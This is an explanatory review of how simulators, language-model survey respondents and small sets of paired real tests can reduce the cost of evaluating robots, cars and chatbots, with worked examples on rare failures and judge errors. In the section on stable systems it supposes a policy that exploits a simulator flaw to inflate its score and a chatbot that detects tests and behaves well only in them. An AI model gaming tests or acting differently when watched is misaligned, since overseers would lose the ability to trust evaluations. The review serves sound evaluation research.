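In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) applied prediction-powered inference to a robot arm and called their method SureSim. They collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a single photograph. Small differences in starting position can change whether a grasp succeeds, so for each real position they averaged 20 simulated attempts from nearby points.

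One policy had learned only to put a tomato on a plate, and the researchers tested it on the other objects. Its real and simulated scores correlated at 0.72. With 60 paired objects and up to 700 simulated ones, SureSim saved over 25% of the real trials. For a more general policy, with a correlation of 0.59, it saved over 20%. The benefit levelled off after about 500 extra simulations, because by then the 60 pairs were the main source of uncertainty.

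The researchers then left out the hardest of the general policy's four starting positions. With the same simulator, the correlation fell to −0.05 and SureSim saved no trials. Much of the simulator's earlier value probably came from predicting that that position was harder than the others. A developer therefore can't assume that a simulator that saves trials on one mix of tasks will save any on another.

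In *Sim2Val*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) used control variates to estimate how close a self-driving car comes to the nearest vehicle. For intersections, they had 138 real driving episodes with matching simulations, plus 781 further simulations. The real and simulated results had a correlation of 0.995, and they calculated that they would have needed 807 real episodes to get the same precision without the simulator. The saving was limited by the number of simulations. With unlimited simulations and the same correlation, the 138 pairs would give about as much precision as nearly 14,000 real episodes.

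The result is impressive, but average distance is much easier to estimate than a crash rate, because every episode gives a distance measurement and almost none includes a crash. The correlation was probably high partly because the simulator rebuilt scenes recorded while the same driving policy was driving.

The same method helped little with a four-legged robot, where the correlation between real and simulated errors in speed was only 0.07. With 200 pairs, the simulations reduced the variance by 0.3%. Luo and colleagues then used 40 of the pairs to train a small network to predict the real error from the simulated one and the robot's instructions, which increased the reduction to 6%. They equate this to saving 38% more real tests, but that figure appears to leave out the training pairs. A 6% reduction in variance is equivalent to running about 6% more tests.

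### Learning from tests without a match

Pairing real and simulated tests is sometimes impractical. In a block-stacking experiment, Luo, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *X4Val*, could not measure the real blocks' positions precisely enough to copy them into the simulator. They had 5,000 simulated attempts and 100 real ones by a separately trained policy. They trained a network to predict success from a picture of the starting position, first on the simulated attempts and then on real ones. They also photographed 200 more real arrangements without running the robot. They used the network's predictions for these photographs in place of the extra simulations, and calculated the correction from real attempts that the network had not trained on. This consistently reduced the variance.

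The largest reduction in the study, 38.4%, came from driving tests that reused results from five earlier versions of a policy. Those tests used a detailed simulator in place of real driving, so the reduction on real roads could be different. For a policy trained in the United States, using American results to help estimate its performance in Germany gave a reduction of 15% to 20%. The American results could only improve the predictions, so the correction still needed German data.

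In *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, Mahboob, Chen and Weng (2026) weight the results of real trials using simulators that don't have to resemble reality closely. Before each real trial, their method uses a varied set of simulators to bet on whether the result will be above or below the average so far. The larger the bet, the more the trial counts in the final estimate. Unequal weights can introduce bias, so the method beats a plain average only when the reduction in variance is larger than the square of the bias.

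### Simulated survey respondents

Savings have been much smaller with simulated people. In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025), language models answered survey questions about diet, living standards and the US Supreme Court. The uncorrected estimates were wrong by an average of 35% to 86%, depending on how the models produced the answers. Correcting them with 100 human answers, and giving the simulated answers the best weight, reduced the average error to between 3% and 5%. But most of that accuracy came from the human answers. Adding the simulated ones helped only as much as collecting 1% to 7% more human answers would have on average, and giving them full weight did as much harm as discarding 32% to 43% of the human answers.

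More human data doesn't necessarily make simulated answers more useful. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, describe an experiment on moral dilemmas that combined 10,000 human decisions with 100,000 simulated ones. The combination was worth at most 11,275 human decisions, which implies a correlation of about 0.35 between the human and simulated answers. They ask whether a researcher with enough human data to estimate the simulator's error reliably might be just as happy with the human data alone. That will often be true for a cheap survey, but a saving of 10% could matter in an expensive medical study.

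Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*, got more from the simulated answers by using them to decide where to collect human ones. In the Twin-2K-500 data, the best weight for the language-model twins was zero on 26 of 68 questions, and using the best weight on every question reduced the mean squared error by only 3.6%. They then assigned more human respondents to the questions that the twins predicted badly, in proportion to the square root of the variance left after the correction, so a question with four times as much remaining variance as another got twice as many respondents. This raised the reduction to 11.4%. An AI developer could similarly run more real tests where the simulator is least informative.

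### Conditions for a valid correction

The pairs and the extra simulations must both represent the conditions of use. Suppose the simulator in the first example overstates the success rate by 10 percentage points on easy tasks and 30 on hard ones, and real use is an even mix of the two. If the developer pairs only easy tasks because they are quicker to set up, the corrected estimate is 72% when the true rate is 62%. Adding more pairs of easy tasks would make the developer more confident in this estimate without correcting the error.

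This condition is hard to meet even in careful research. Badithela and colleagues took most of their extra simulated objects from existing 3D libraries, because no large collection of real objects with matching models exists. If the library objects are easier to grasp than the real ones, the paired tests won't correct for the difference.

Testers can still favour some cases if they use importance sampling and know the probability of choosing each one. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) studies how to choose informative robot trials that vary in camera angle, table height and object position, with a limit of 100 trials. Choosing trials this way can save effort, but the developer can't treat the results as a random sample.

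The system under test also has to stay the same. Suppose a new version of the robot's policy learns to exploit a flaw in the simulator, so its simulated success rate rises from 82% to 95% while its real rate stays at 70%. Subtracting the old 10-point gap gives an estimate of 85%, which is 15 points too high. The developer therefore needs new pairs after each substantial change to the system or the simulator. Paired tests can't reveal a change in behaviour that affects both tests in a pair. If a chatbot recognises both the real and the simulated conversation as tests, it may behave well in both and badly in ordinary use.

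If developers check the results repeatedly and stop testing when they look good enough, an ordinary margin of error can mislead them, because it assumes that the number of tests doesn't depend on the results. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* gives a bound on new kinds of failure that holds no matter when the developer stops.

### Reliable scoring

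The correction treats the real results as ground truth, so someone has to score them accurately. An automated judge may not be accurate enough when failures are rare. Suppose one in a thousand of a chatbot's replies is harmful, and the judge flags 90% of the harmful replies but also 1% of the harmless ones. It will flag about 1.1% of all replies, which is 11 times the true rate of harmful ones.

In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) correct for such mistakes with a small set of human labels. They estimate the failure rate together with the judge's two error rates, using the labels to limit the range of values those error rates can take. This introduces some bias but reduces variance. A version that allows the judge's accuracy to vary with its confidence had up to 30% less mean squared error than the best rival method. But if only one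 reply in a thousand is harmful, 500 randomly chosen replies will probably contain none, so human labels for them would give almost no information about how often the judge misses harm.

People are also more likely to miss a failure when failures are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes the same well-documented tendency in tasks such as looking for abnormal blood cells. If human reviewers miss half the failures, the correction will pull a more accurate simulator towards their mistakes.

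### Averages and rare failures

A correct average can hide complete failure in some conditions. A success rate of 72% could mean that the robot succeeds 80% of the time with nine-tenths of objects and never with the rest. The developer could estimate each group separately, but only about ten of 100 pairs would involve the difficult objects, and someone would have to know which objects to group together. An attacker can look for the difficult cases and use only those. Luo and colleagues note that their method is only one part of validation, and that measuring extreme outcomes and targeting known failures are also critical.

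Rare failures cause a different problem. If the true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, there is a 99% chance that 100 pairs contain no real failure. If the simulator shows none in those pairs either, every difference is zero, so the correction and its calculated standard error are also zero. The estimate is then the simulated failure rate, even though it looks as if the developer has checked it against reality. For those 100 pairs, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 3%, about 300 times the true rate.

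Even an excellent simulator leaves a lot of real testing to do when failures are rare. Suppose a system fails once in a million trials, and the simulator reproduces nine in ten of these failures, with one false alarm for every nine it gets right. The correlation between simulated and real results is about 0.9, so the developer needs only 19% as many real tests. Measuring the failure rate with a standard error of 20% of its value would take about 25 million real tests without the simulator and nearly 5 million with it. The developer can't run those tests if each failure could kill someone.

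Rare failures are easier to measure when they are harmless to produce. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) estimates how often language models write faulty code, which a program can check safely. With 1,024 labelled outputs, its estimates mostly agreed with direct counts for failure rates as low as a few in 100,000. For most of the rates measured, directly sampling the same number of outputs found no failures.

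### When real failures are too rare or too harmful to observe

Near-misses are more common than crashes, so a developer can measure them with fewer real tests. Suppose one drive in 200 includes a near-miss and one near-miss in 500 ends in a crash, so there is one crash in 100,000 drives. In 10,000 real drives, the developer can expect about 50 near-misses, enough to estimate how often they happen, but probably no crash. The developer has to estimate the share of near-misses that become crashes from other data, such as records of human drivers, and that share may be different for a machine. For example, a car that can't see a certain kind of lorry might hit one without ever having had a near-miss.

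Simulators may also predict near-misses less well than average distances. One *Sim2Val* experiment used a simple simulator to predict the results of a more detailed one. The correlation was only about 0.43 for the share of drives in which the car came within a second of a collision.

Developers can use records of past incidents to test whether a simulator can reproduce real failures. If it reproduces 18 of 20 known incidents, the 95% confidence interval for the share it can reproduce is about 68% to 99%. This helps show whether the simulator includes the right dangers, but it doesn't give a failure rate unless the developer also knows how many uneventful cases there were. Incident records also leave out failures that nobody noticed or reported, and most of the records involve older systems.

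Experts can also judge how wrong the simulator might be. Suppose the simulated failure rate is one in ten million and experts believe the real rate is at most ten times higher. The developer can then argue for a limit of one in a million, but the factor of ten is a judgement about model discrepancy that the tests don't support. The developer should state this and check whether they would still release the system if the factor were 100.

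Checks after release provide observations from actual use. A company whose chatbot has 100 million conversations a day could give a new model 1% of them and collect a million in a day. If it finds no failure of a certain kind, the 3/n rule puts the rate below about three in a million, or six in a million if its grader catches only half of such failures. The company should decide in advance which results would make it withdraw the model. This is a reasonable way to look for failures that the company can detect quickly and fix, but a poor way to look for fatal ones, because someone would have to die before the company observed one.
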